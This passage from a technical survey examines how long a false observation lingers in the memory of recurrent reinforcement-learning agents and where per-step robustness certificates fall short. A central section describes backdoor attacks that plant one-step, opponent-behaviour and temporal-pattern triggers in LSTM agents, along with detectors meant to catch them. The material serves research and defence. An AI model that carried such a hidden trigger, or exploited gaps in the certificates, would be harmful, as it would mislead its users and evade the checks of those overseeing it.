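In another experiment, Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state more strongly by adding Gaussian noise to every unit at one step, while leaving the environment alone. In mazes and most Procgen games, the hidden state left its loop briefly and then returned to it. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it took much longer to settle in some runs. The agent in these games mostly reacts to enemies, projectiles or fish whose movements it doesn't fully control, so it rarely sees the same sequence of observations twice. Li and colleagues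 think this weakens the repetition that would otherwise bring the hidden state back to its loop.

The plots from this experiment show the hidden state only along the few directions in which the clean run varies most. They would not show a difference in any other direction, even though the transplant experiments in the same mazes showed that a few directions can determine the route. The noise also does not represent a bad observation well. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so in a state of 256 units only about 6% of its length falls along any one direction. A false observation enters through the input weights, which training has shaped to change the state along the directions that the policy uses.

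A limit cycle pulls a perturbed state back onto the loop, but not necessarily to the point the clean run has reached by then. An agent can therefore return to its usual route and still stay one step behind the clean run indefinitely.

### How a memory can converge and still mislead the agent

The LRU shows that the two studies' results can both be true of the same agent, although they seem to disagree. Two LRU states that receive the same inputs always converge eventually, so a long enough recording would give a negative λ for the memory of the agent that chose a different action 100 steps after a noisy frame.

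The reason is that λ reveals the direction of change but can hide how slow it is. The sum in the formula collapses, because each distance appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and leaves

λ = log(δ_{t+K} / δ_t) / (K − 1).

Suppose the difference between two runs has a half-life of 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, only 0.1% of it remains and λ is about −0.007, which counts as convergence. But after 100 steps, half of the difference remains, which may be enough to change a decision.

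The collapsed formula also shows that λ depends only on the first and last distances. If the distance grows from 0.001 to 1 in the first 50 steps and then shrinks to 0.0001 by step 1,000, λ is −0.0023. The agent would still have made its decision at step 50 with an error 1,000 times the initial one.

Li and colleagues also examined individual steps. For a GRU agent repeating a maze route, they computed the Jacobian of the memory at 50 successive points, leaving out the observations and treating the updates as a continuous flow. All the eigenvalues had negative real parts, which suggests that small differences shrink. Eigenvalues can miss temporary growth, though. Consider a memory with two units and the update matrix

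| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| To unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.5 (−0.5 in the continuous version), so every difference eventually dies out. But a difference of 1 in unit 2 creates a difference of 10 in unit 1 at the next step, and unit 1's difference takes eight steps to fall below 1.

Repetition also helps an agent recover. An agent that follows the same route many times can make up for a wrong turn on the next attempt, and each attempt brings the same observations, which help restore its usual state. The T-maze allows only one attempt, so an agent that reaches the junction while its memory is still disturbed makes the wrong choice, even if its hidden state would have recovered 200 steps later.

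The size of the disturbance may also matter, because a negative λ for tiny disturbances only describes what happens close to the agent's current loop. The GRU that Li and colleagues started from random hidden states had many cycles, so a large enough disturbance could push the memory from one cycle into another, and it might never return. They did not test whether a noisy frame can do that. They also note that they studied only episodic tasks, so agents in continuous tasks may behave differently.

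### An LSTM with the wrong starting state

For LSTM agents, the closest measurement comes from an older study of training. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) presented R2D2, an LSTM agent that learns from recorded sequences of earlier play. When a training sequence starts in the middle of an episode, the network needs an initial hidden state. The state saved with the recording is stale because the network's weights have changed since then. Starting from zeros instead discards all information from earlier in the episode.

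Either way, the LSTM starts with the wrong memory and then receives correct observations, so the length of its recovery indicates how long an error can last. Kapturowski and colleagues replayed 80-step sequences from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. They compared the action values from each starting method with those the same network produced from the hidden state recorded at the same step. The discrepancy was much larger when the LSTM started from zeros than when it started from a stored state. It had fallen a great deal by the last step, but starting from zeros was still clearly worse.

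Their remedy, called burn-in, ran the network over the first 20 or 40 steps of a sequence without training on them, so that the memory could partly recover. On its own, burn-in reduced the error at the start of the training portion but made little difference at the end. Combining it with stored states worked best.

These results suggest that 80 correct observations do not always repair an LSTM's memory. They can't be used to calculate a half-life for the effect of one bad observation, because the whole state was wrong at the start and may have lacked information that later frames never repeated. The compared agents were also trained with different methods, and an agent that always starts from a zero state during training has less reason to rely on its memory.

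The LSTM agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained to navigate houses used up to about 1,000 past observations, which suggests much longer lags. The effect of a false observation could plausibly last as long, but nobody inserted one.

### GRU and linear memory in air hockey

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, September 2026) provides the closest comparison between recurrent cells on the same task. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey, and it acts 50 times a second. It sees the puck for five steps while its mallet is locked in place, then loses sight of it for up to 400 milliseconds, or 20 steps. To save the shot, it has to remember where the puck was and how it was moving.

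They first trained a DreamerV3 agent, then trained several small student networks to copy its actions. One student used a GRU with 64 units. Another used a memory of the same size with a purely linear update, in which each unit has a fixed retention factor, much as in an LRU. The linear units started training with timescales spread between 2 and 100 steps. The two students were identical apart from their memory.

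To confirm that the task needs memory, Fan and Obst erased the teacher's recurrent state when the puck disappeared. The teacher's save rate for 400-millisecond blackouts fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, which shows how much losing a correct memory can hurt performance when later observations can't replace it. They never reset the state while the puck was visible, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the teacher would have recovered in that case.

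With accurate observations, the linear student saved 98.3% of shots after a 400-millisecond blackout and the GRU student saved 97.8%. Fan and Obst then added random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 or 5 millimetres, to every visible puck position without retraining the students. The smaller errors had almost no effect. The table gives the save rates on a fresh set of shots and includes a student whose linear memory had an added nonlinear part.

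| Policy | Puck always visible, no noise | Puck always visible, 5 mm noise | 400 ms blackout, no noise | 400 ms blackout, 5 mm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Linear with a nonlinear part | 98.5% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| GRU | 99.4% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 92.9% |
| DreamerV3 teacher | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

The noise lowered the GRU's performance by 3.9 percentage points with a blackout, compared with 1.5 when the puck stayed in view. This difference is expected if the errors persist in memory until new observations correct them. During the blackout, the agent had only five noisy readings to work from, which were up to 20 steps old by the time it saw the puck again. With noise and a blackout, the linear student beat the GRU by 5.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.0). Fan and Obst do not know why, and they caution against a general ranking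 of the cells.

An error in this task can also grow while the agent holds it in memory. Suppose an agent fits the best straight line to five consecutive puck positions and extends it to predict where the puck will be 20 steps later. A 5-millimetre error in the last position alone shifts the prediction by 23 millimetres. The same error in the middle position shifts it by only 1 millimetre, because it does not change the estimated speed. The effect of a perturbed observation can therefore depend heavily on which of the five frames it hits, even when the agent uses all five sensibly.

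A linear memory whose contents all fade can still produce this kind of growth. If a bad reading enters two units with retention factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and the policy uses the difference between them, the two errors cancel at first. Twenty steps later, the difference is about 0.7 times the original error, because the error has mostly faded from the second unit but not from the first.

One of the students again shows that the environment can help carry information. This student, a network without recurrence, received the last ten puck observations, which cover about 200 milliseconds. By the end of a 400-millisecond blackout, its window contained no sighting of the puck, yet it still saved 86% of shots. It may have relied on the position of its own arm, which had already begun to move towards the puck. Fan and Obst could not tell whether this or some other cue explains the result.

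The linear student succeeded even though its memory has fixed retention factors, like that of the LRU agent that a noisy frame could disturb for 100 steps, so the kind of cell isn't the only thing that matters. A 5-millimetre error still gives a plausible position for the puck, while a frame of noise resembles nothing in training. The air-hockey students also learned by copying a teacher's actions, not by estimating values from rewards, and Fan and Obst counted saved shots rather than changes in the agent's preferences.

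### The measurements side by side

The table lists what researchers disturbed, for how long they followed the effect, and what they found. None of the rows reports a half-life.

| Memory | Agent and task | Disturbance | Lag or horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | R2D2, DeepMind Lab (Kapturowski and colleagues) | Starting state replaced with zeros | 80 steps | Values still less accurate than from a stored state |
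| LSTM | House navigation (Wijmans and colleagues) | Older history removed | About 1,000 steps | Performance improved with history up to this length |
| GRU | PPO agent in a video game (Wang and colleagues) | One noisy frame early in the episode | Later in the same episode | Action probabilities changed |
| GRU | Mazes and Jumper (Li and colleagues) | Tiny change to the state | Average over 1,000 steps | Runs converged |
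| GRU | Air hockey (Fan and Obst) | 5 mm noise in all visible puck positions | 20-step blackout | Save rate fell from 96.8% to 92.9% |
| LRU | CartPole (Wang and colleagues) | One noisy frame | 50 and 100 steps | Selected action changed |
| LRU | BattleShip and MineSweeper (Wang and colleagues) | First few frames shuffled | Later in the same episode | Decisions changed |
| Other linear memory | Air hockey (Fan and Obst) | 5 mm noise in all visible puck positions | 20-step blackout | No drop in save rate |
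| Mamba | Jumper (Li and colleagues) | Tiny change to the state | Average over 1,000 steps | Runs converged |
| DreamerV3 recurrent state | Air hockey (Fan and Obst) | State erased | 20-step blackout | Save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2% |

Only the rows for the GRU agent trained with PPO and the LRU agent on CartPole involve a single altered observation. In both, the noise was too large to fit within a small ε. The experiments with small disturbances changed the state directly or altered every visible observation.

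### Comparisons nobody has made

The most important missing evidence is a comparison of the effect's half-life in LSTM and GRU agents trained on the same tasks, with one observation changed within a small bound. Without it, there is no good basis for calling either cell safer. The gate equations alone don't show which is safer, because an LSTM can keep an error in its cell state while the output gate blocks it from the output, and a GRU can move to a different resting state after one strong input.

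Results for different cells are hard to combine after the fact because the agents were trained on different tasks. A GRU trained on Jumper and an LSTM trained to navigate houses may have different half-lives simply because one task requires more history than the other. A fair comparison would need the same task and agents that perform equally well, since an agent that never learned to use its memory would recover from a false observation very quickly.

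It is also unknown how the effect changes with the size of the perturbation. An LRU's state responds in proportion to the image network's output, so halving that output halves the trace. Image networks, GRUs and LSTMs don't respond in proportion to their inputs, so the result with a noisy frame at 100 steps can't be scaled down to predict the effect of a change too small to see.

The studies with the longest lags did not link a trace in memory to lower reward. Wang and colleagues found changed actions after 100 steps, but they kept the recording fixed. Fan and Obst counted failures, but only for blackouts of at most 25 steps. Nobody has run a trained LSTM or GRU agent through one small perturbation followed by 100 clean steps and counted how often it fails.

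## LSTM agents trained to react long after a brief trigger

Backdoor experiments show how long an LSTM can retain a brief input when its training rewards retaining it, but they cannot give the half-life of a perturbation in a normally trained agent. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and a chosen input, the trigger, later activates. The attacker controls the training, perhaps as a contractor or the publisher of a ready-made model, so does not need to search a finished network for a weakness.

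Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the misbehaviour lasts only as long as the trigger is visible. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor that stays active after the trigger has gone.

### A one-step trigger in a grid world

The agent starts in the bottom row of a grid and must reach a destination at the top right without falling into a hole. It sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, and the holes' positions change between episodes. The attacker wants the agent to go to the top left instead. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for a single step.

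Training mixed two versions of the task. In the normal version, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. In the other, the trigger appeared at a random step, and from then on the agent received that reward only for reaching the top left. Falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination gave a reward of −1, and everything else gave 0. An agent could therefore succeed in both versions only by remembering whether it had seen the trigger. The training procedure more often chose the version in which the agent was doing worse, and it moved from simple grids to harder ones.

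Yang and colleagues compared one backdoored agent with one clean agent trained only on the normal version. Both had two LSTM layers, of 64 and 32 units, and trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. On those grids without the trigger, the two success rates were 94.8% and 93.4%, but the paper is unclear about which agent had which rate. The table gives success rates over 1,000 trials on some of the other grids. With the trigger, success means reaching the attacker's destination.

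| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

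The trigger worked almost every time on grids much larger than those in training. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent did worse on large grids, and on the 23-by-23 grid with no holes it always went to the attacker's destination. (All 1,000 trials on that grid are identical, so they count as one failure.) Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger, meaning a series of ordinary observations that switches the backdoor on.

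The experiment shows a persistent effect but not a delayed one. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also train an agent to behave normally after the trigger and change course only at a later critical decision, but they did not build such an agent.

### Three responses in single units

To see where the agent kept the trigger, Yang and colleagues recorded the LSTM units of both agents on 27-by-27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. Each agent played 350 episodes without the trigger and 350 in which it appeared at step 12. Crossing the grid takes at least 26 moves, so the backdoored agent had to remember the trigger for 14 steps or more. The units responded in three ways:

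- An impulse response, in which the unit reacts strongly for a short time and then returns to its normal range.
- No significant response.
- A step response, in which the unit leaves its normal range and stays outside it for a long time.

Both agents had units that gave an impulse response and units that gave none. Only the backdoored agent had units with a step response.

Yang and colleagues then changed the values of some step-response units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes but switched destinations, and the edit could switch it in either direction. Because the edit changed only the memory, a different position in the grid cannot have caused the switch. These units therefore controlled the agent's goal. Other backdoored agents behaved similarly.

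A step response can come from a unit with two stable states or from one whose forget gate is so close to 1 that the change hardly fades within an episode. The recordings do not show which mechanism produced the response in this agent.

The same units left their normal range during the unintentional trigger, between about steps 23 and 30 on the empty 23-by-23 grid, although no patch had appeared. In another episode the trigger appeared, but one of these units dropped back at step 20 and the agent stopped pursuing the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the input gate suddenly saturated or the forget gate suddenly closed, but they did not test this.

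### What the clean agent's recovery is evidence for

The clean agent had the same architecture and received the same patch. Its units reacted and then recovered, and it still reached the user's destination. An odd input therefore does not automatically have a long-lasting effect on an LSTM. In this comparison, the difference came from training, which rewarded only one agent for remembering the patch.

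That is a good reason not to assume that every LSTM agent is vulnerable to delayed effects, but one small experiment is limited evidence. The clean agent's destination was always the top right, so it never needed to store a goal. An agent that has to follow a sign seen once, as in the T-maze, needs a lasting change in memory, and ordinary training would reward it for developing one. Yang and colleagues expect some clean agents to show step responses, for instance when an agent is stuck and must make a long U-turn, so they conclude that a step response would not be enough to identify a backdoor.

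The method could also have missed a weak lasting effect. The holes were in different places in every episode, so the runs were not paired, and the comparison was between averages over 350 episodes. A difference would not stand out if it was smaller than the normal variation between grids, or if it was large but occurred in only a few episodes. The patch was also not designed to disturb the clean agent, and a perturbation computed from that agent's weights might have had a longer effect.

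Nor does the result extend to other memory cells, since a single noisy frame did change the later actions of normally trained LRU agents.

### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

Placing a patch in the agent's view requires control over its observations. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the attacker controls only an opponent in a two-player game, and the trigger is something the opponent does. The games pit simulated humanoid or four-legged robots against each other. In Run to Goal, each robot tries to cross its finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, one tries to block the other, and in Sumo, each tries to make the other fall.

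The designers gave the victim a two-layer LSTM so that it could remember the trigger after the opponent resumed normal play. They expected this memory to decay over at most hundreds of steps, so they planted a policy that loses quickly. They trained this policy to minimise its usual reward, with an extra penalty for every step. It lost in 40 to 223 steps on average, depending on the game, which was 12% to 51% faster than an agent that did nothing.

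They then wrote a program that followed a winning policy until a flag recorded the trigger, and the losing policy from then on. The LSTM learned to imitate recordings of this program. The recordings left out the flag, so the network had to recognise the trigger from its observations.

The trigger was standing still at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it came about 60 steps in. The table gives the victim's results over 1,000 games, and the remaining games were ties.

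| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim won far less often in all four games. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, it also lost less often, because 69.3% of the triggered games were ties.

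These results are weaker evidence about memory than the grid-world results. An opponent that pauses for ten steps is ten steps behind for the rest of the race, and the victim may be able to see that without remembering the pause. A robot that has fallen over also tends to lose the game regardless of what its LSTM has stored. Wang, Javed and colleagues did not edit or replace the hidden state to rule out these explanations. They also give no win rate for a clean agent against an opponent that briefly stands still and then plays normally. They note that a motionless robot can block the other's path in Run to Goal, so the pause itself may account for part of the drop there.

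The shortest trigger Wang, Javed and colleagues tested lasted five steps, though they argue that one step could be enough. According to their table, the four-legged victim won 40.9% of its games with a five-step trigger and 5.0% with a 100-step trigger. In the accompanying text, they claim that longer triggers raise the win rate, which fits the table only if they mean the opponent's win rate.

Ordinary training did not remove the backdoor either. After 200 further rounds of training on 1,000 normal games, the victim's win rate against the trigger rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and fell by 5 in the fourth. Another 500 rounds changed almost nothing. Wang, Javed and colleagues think this is because the trigger rarely occurs in normal play, so the network gets no training that would make it unlearn its response.

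### Patterns over time and effects with a set length

A trigger can also consist of several observations that each look normal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted such triggers in an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The agent was a recurrent Q-network with two LSTM layers. Each trigger was a set of conditions on four to six consecutive observations. For example, one value might have to exceed the previous one by 90 to 100, and the next might have to be 12 to 25 lower. A customer could activate a trigger by submitting a series of jobs that met its conditions.

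During training, the reward r became 1 − r for a fixed number of steps, between three and seven, after each trigger, then returned to normal. The trained agents misbehaved after 97.5% of triggers and otherwise kept 97.8% of a normal agent's performance. The misbehaviour lasted close to the intended number of steps.

The network has to put the pattern together from several inputs, act on it for a set time and then stop, so a fading trace with one half-life doesn't describe this behaviour well. Yu, Liu and colleagues limited both the pattern and the effect to ten steps in their main tests, because they expected longer ones to need a larger LSTM and more training. They also tried an effect of 42 steps, which did more damage. The environment added further delay. When two attacks came close together, the second caused longer waits because the agent had not yet cleared the disruption left by the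 first.

Similar triggers exist for other agents. *Don't Watch Me* (2022) describes one for a driving agent with a GRU, again with a set duration. *BLAST* (2025) uses a short series of moves to activate one agent in a cooperative team, and that agent then makes the whole team lose.

### Detection while the agent is running

Yang and colleagues proposed watching the LSTM's internal values and resetting them if they leave their normal range. Current online detectors mostly watch behaviour instead. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability p_{t,k} that the agent gives to action k at step t with the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k from clean runs:

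BDS_t = ½ Σ_k ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / σ_k)².

If this drift score stays above its clean-run 95th percentile for five steps in a row, the defence begins overriding the agent. At each step, with probability ½, it replaces the agent's action with the one that was most common at that point in clean runs. For games with several agents, the detector also tracks how abruptly the distribution of scores changes.

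The detector's AUC against BackdooRL was 0.96 to 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The defence raised the victims' win rates from 16–19% to 37–50%, about the level of untriggered games. Yu, Yin and colleagues also tested an Atari trigger in which a patch appears in a different corner of the screen in each of four consecutive frames, after which the agent misbehaves. The defence recovered 98% of the lost performance, compared with 87.5% and 74% for two earlier methods that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent. It recovered 95% for sequential triggers in cooperative teams.

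Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, address the harder problem of identifying the individual steps at which a backdoor is active, and report more modest results. Their detector learns from clean episodes and flags observation-action pairs that are unfamiliar given the history. Its average AUC was 0.859 against BackdooRL-type attacks on feed-forward and LSTM victims, and it remained effective for triggers of 5 to 20 steps.

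Both detectors depend on something unusual in what the agent sees or does, so they may have nothing to flag while a false memory is dormant and the agent acts normally. BehaviorGuard's five-step rule would also be too slow to catch a single wrong turn at a junction, or the scheduling backdoors that last three or four steps. Yu, Yin and colleagues do find that backdoored policies have slightly unusual action probabilities even without the trigger, which could expose such an agent earlier. But this drift comes from planting a second policy in the network, so it would not help detect a normally trained agent that has misread one observation. Yu, Yin and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise the drift to future work.

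*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the trigger before the agent is deployed. It searches a simulator for sequences of opponent actions that make the agent do badly, and during play it replans the agent's move when the opponent's actions resemble one of these sequences. In a humanoid game, this raised the agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

### Planting a trigger and finding one

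The grid-world agent shows that an LSTM can retain a one-step input until the end of an episode and that this input can determine the outcome. None of these backdoor experiments tests whether an attacker can find such an input for an agent that someone else trained normally. Their attackers chose the trigger first and then trained the network to respond to it, whereas an attacker facing a finished agent cannot change its weights. The agent may have no unit that retains a false input for long, or changing that unit's activation enough may require a larger perturbation than the budget allows.

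The unintentional triggers are the closest evidence for a similar effect in normally trained agents, because ordinary observations flipped the agent's goal even though no one had trained it to respond to them that way. But the network already contained a unit for switching goals and a complete second policy. A normally trained agent might have both if its task involves remembering a cue, such as one showing which of two corridors to take. Yang and colleagues regard their unintentional triggers as a kind of adversarial example, and they list as an open question how to construct such examples efficiently for LSTM networks in general.

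## Why per-step robustness tests miss delayed failures

Many robustness tests for reinforcement-learning agents check, one step at a time, whether changing the current observation changes the current action. If an agent has no memory and chooses from a few discrete actions, passing this test at every step of an episode proves that no allowed attack can alter the episode. The proof doesn't hold for a recurrent agent, which can pass at every step and still fail long after a single perturbed observation.

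### The per-step condition

Write π(h) for the action that an agent selects in hidden state h, with any random draw held fixed. The tester records a clean run and then checks each of its steps separately. The agent passes at step t if

π(f(h_{t−1}, o_t + δ)) = π(f(h_{t−1}, o_t)) for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

Both sides start from the clean hidden state h_{t−1}. For a memoryless agent, the condition reduces to π(o_t + δ) = π(o_t).

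Suppose that a memoryless agent with a discrete set of actions passes at every step. An attacker then perturbs as many observations as it likes, each by at most ε, while the environment and the agent draw the same random numbers as before. A short induction proves that the attacked run is identical to the clean one:

1. Both runs start in the same environment state.
2. If both runs are in the same state at step t, the true observation o_t is also the same. The attacked agent sees o_t + δ_t, but the check at step t covered every allowed δ_t, so the agent selects the clean action. The same state, action and random numbers produce the same reward and the same next state.

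The proof holds whatever the attacker knows and however it chooses its perturbations. An attacker with ten options at each of 500 steps has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, and 5,000 checks rule them all out. The result covers only one run, because different random numbers lead to different observations, which need their own checks.

### Where the induction fails

Now let the agent be recurrent, and let the attacker perturb o_t and nothing else. The hidden state was clean until then, so the check at step t applies and the action is unchanged. The environment therefore moves to the same state, and the next observation is the same too. But the agent's memory now holds h̃_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t + δ), so its next action is

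π(f(h̃_t, o_{t+1})).

The check at step t+1 examined π(f(h_t, o_{t+1} + δ′)), which perturbs the observation but uses the clean memory h_t. It therefore doesn't cover an agent whose memory may have been changed by the perturbed observation at step t. For a recurrent agent, the test rules out only an immediate effect of the first perturbed observation, so later actions could still be affected.

In the T-maze, an agent can pass all 41 checks from the cue to the junction even when the false cue is within the budget ε, as long as no perturbation at the junction can outweigh the correct cue in memory.

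| Step | Memory in the check | Action in the check | Memory after a false cue | Action after a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Empty | Forward for every δ | Empty until the cue arrives | Forward |
| Corridor | "Left" | Forward for every δ | "Right" | Forward |
| Junction | "Left" | Left for every δ | "Right" | Right |

Only the check at the junction depends on the stored direction, and the tester runs it with the correct direction in memory.

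To repair the induction, the tester would have to follow every hidden state that the attacker could produce. Let H_t be the set of those states at step t:

H_t = { f(h, o_t + δ) : h in H_{t−1}, |δ| ≤ ε }.

If every state in H_t leads to the clean action at every t, then no sequence of perturbations changes the run. But these sets can become large. For example, suppose a linear memory unit has a retention factor of 0.99 and a perturbation can shift it by up to 0.01 per step. One perturbation moves the unit by at most 0.01, but an attacker who perturbs every step can eventually move it by almost 1. For an LSTM or GRU, a tester can usually compute only an outer estimate of each set, and the errors in these estimates also accumulate over time.

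### Frame stacks and continuous actions

An agent that reads the last four frames has the same problem for a short time. If each check perturbs only the newest frame, a frame altered at step t stays in the stack for three more steps, but the checks at those steps use a clean copy of it. If the agent's actions still match the clean run through step t+3, the stack then contains only clean frames and the perturbation has no further effect.

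The tester can also remove the gap by perturbing all four frames in every check, so that the attacked stack always lies within the tested range. If ε limits the change to each pixel, it can stay the same. If ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the change (the square root of the summed squares), four frames that each change by ε put the stack 2ε away from the clean one, so the check needs a radius of 2ε. For a recurrent agent, the equivalent check would have to perturb every observation in the episode so far.

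*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a realistic model of attacks on frame stacks. The attacker can alter each frame only once, when it arrives, and the alteration stays in the frame for as long as the agent uses it. The paper's reason for this limit is that an attacker can affect what an agent observes but not necessarily its memory of earlier observations.

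With continuous actions, the induction fails even for agents without memory. Requiring the action to stay exactly the same is too strict, so a tester has to accept changes up to some tolerance. The attacked run then reaches a slightly different state, where the agent receives an observation that no check covered. Kumar and colleagues point out that certificates for the action at each state don't carry over to such tasks.

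How much a tolerated change matters depends on the environment. Suppose each action may be off by 0.01 and the error adds directly to a car's sideways position. If the agent's steering removes a tenth of the existing error at every step, the total error never exceeds 0.1. If nothing corrects it, the error reaches 1 after 100 steps. If the error also grows by 5% per step, roughly as with the mass on a line, it reaches 26 over the same 100 steps.

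### The state-adversarial model

Much of the testing literature uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalised observation attacks. The attacker's perturbation ν depends only on the current state, so the agent sees the same false state ν(s) whenever the environment is in state s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues justify this with the attacks known at the time, which computed a perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed weights.

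This restriction does not weaken an attacker facing a memoryless agent. The agent and the environment together form a decision process with state s, and the best strategy needs only s. For a recurrent agent, the combined state is the pair (s, h). An attacker who sees only s cannot tell whether an earlier false cue is still stored in memory, so it may waste later perturbations or even reverse the effect of earlier ones. The model also cannot always describe a single perturbed observation, because an agent that returns to the same state meets the same perturbation again.

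The model comes with a guarantee that does allow small changes in the agent's behaviour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst attacker can lower the expected return by at most

α · D, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r_max.

Here r_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and D is the largest change a perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities at any single state. D is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

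With γ = 0.99, the constant α is about 19,800 times r_max, while the return can never fall by more than 200 times r_max. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01. For an agent that draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution, D stays that low only if no perturbation moves the mean by more than about a fortieth of the standard deviation.

The theorem requires that perturbations leave the true state unchanged. In a recurrent agent, a perturbed observation changes the hidden state h, so h cannot be treated as part of the true state. One can instead count the new hidden state as part of the agent's action. The theorem then holds, but any perturbation that changes the hidden state gives D = 1, because the clean and perturbed updates produce different vectors. This makes the bound useless even for disturbances that would fade harmlessly within a few steps.

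In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the same group used the model to argue for memory. In a small grid world, the best attacker ν made a memoryless agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy with eight memory states, computed against that same attacker, earned nearly the full reward. However, the attacker had been optimised against the memoryless agent and stayed fixed. An attacker that could see which memory state was active would have been a harder test.

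### Certified actions in CROP

A certificate replaces a search for harmful perturbations with a proof that none exists below a certain size. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compute such a size for every step of an episode. Their method applies to agents that estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 10,000 copies of the observation and averages the resulting values. Averaging limits how quickly the values can change as the observation changes, so the gap between the best and second-best actions yields a safe radius:

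r_t = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the two actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative normal distribution. No perturbation with a total change below r_t alters the action, up to a small chance of sampling error. The certificate applies to the agent that acts on the averaged values, not to the original agent.

In an invented example with σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.014. The Atari images used by Wu, Li and colleagues contain 100,800 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change as large as the radius, spread evenly across an image, moves each value by 0.00004, about a hundredth of one level in 8-bit colour. If the change is concentrated on a single value, it moves that value by three to four levels.

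If ε is smaller than every radius in the episode, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the return stays the same. This is the induction argument for memoryless agents, and it has the same gap when applied to recurrent ones. Wu, Li and colleagues also report the share of steps with a radius above a given size, a measure on which the T-maze agent could score 100%.

The paper states that its method treats each step independently and suggests extending it to windows of several consecutive steps. This extension would catch failures after short delays if it carried the altered memory through the window. A ten-step window would still miss a failure caused by altering a cue that the agent uses 40 steps later.

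CROP also includes a method for perturbations large enough to change some actions. It simulates the results of every action that the attacker could induce and builds a tree of possible episodes. The lowest return in the tree is a guaranteed minimum. This method does detect failures that the environment delays. If a perturbation can make a car swerve and the swerve leads to a crash 30 steps later, one branch of the tree contains the crash.

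At the cue in the T-maze, however, the attacker cannot change the action, so the tree has a single branch and the method does not simulate a second version of the agent's memory. Adding branches for altered memories would be difficult because altered hidden states form a continuum, whereas an Atari agent has only a handful of actions. Even without those branches, the tree can grow exponentially, and Wu, Li and colleagues limited the episodes to 200 steps. The analysis would therefore miss a failure at step 230 caused by a perturbation at step 190, whatever kind of memory the agent had.

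### Average reward under constant attack

The most common test measures an agent's reward under attack. The learned-adversary study of 2021 did this for feed-forward and LSTM agents in four simulated walking and running tasks. It perturbed the observation at every step, changing each sensor value by at most ε, and averaged the reward over 50 episodes. Each agent faced six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries. The table gives the lowest average reward under any attack, except in the last column, which gives the adversarially trained LSTM agent's reward without an attack.

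| Task | ε | Feed-forward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feed-forward, adversarial training | LSTM, adversarial training | The same LSTM, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 3,487 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,920 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 5,612 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 5,766 |

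With ordinary training, the LSTM agents did little better than the feed-forward ones, and in HalfCheetah they did worse. With adversarial training, they did better in every task.

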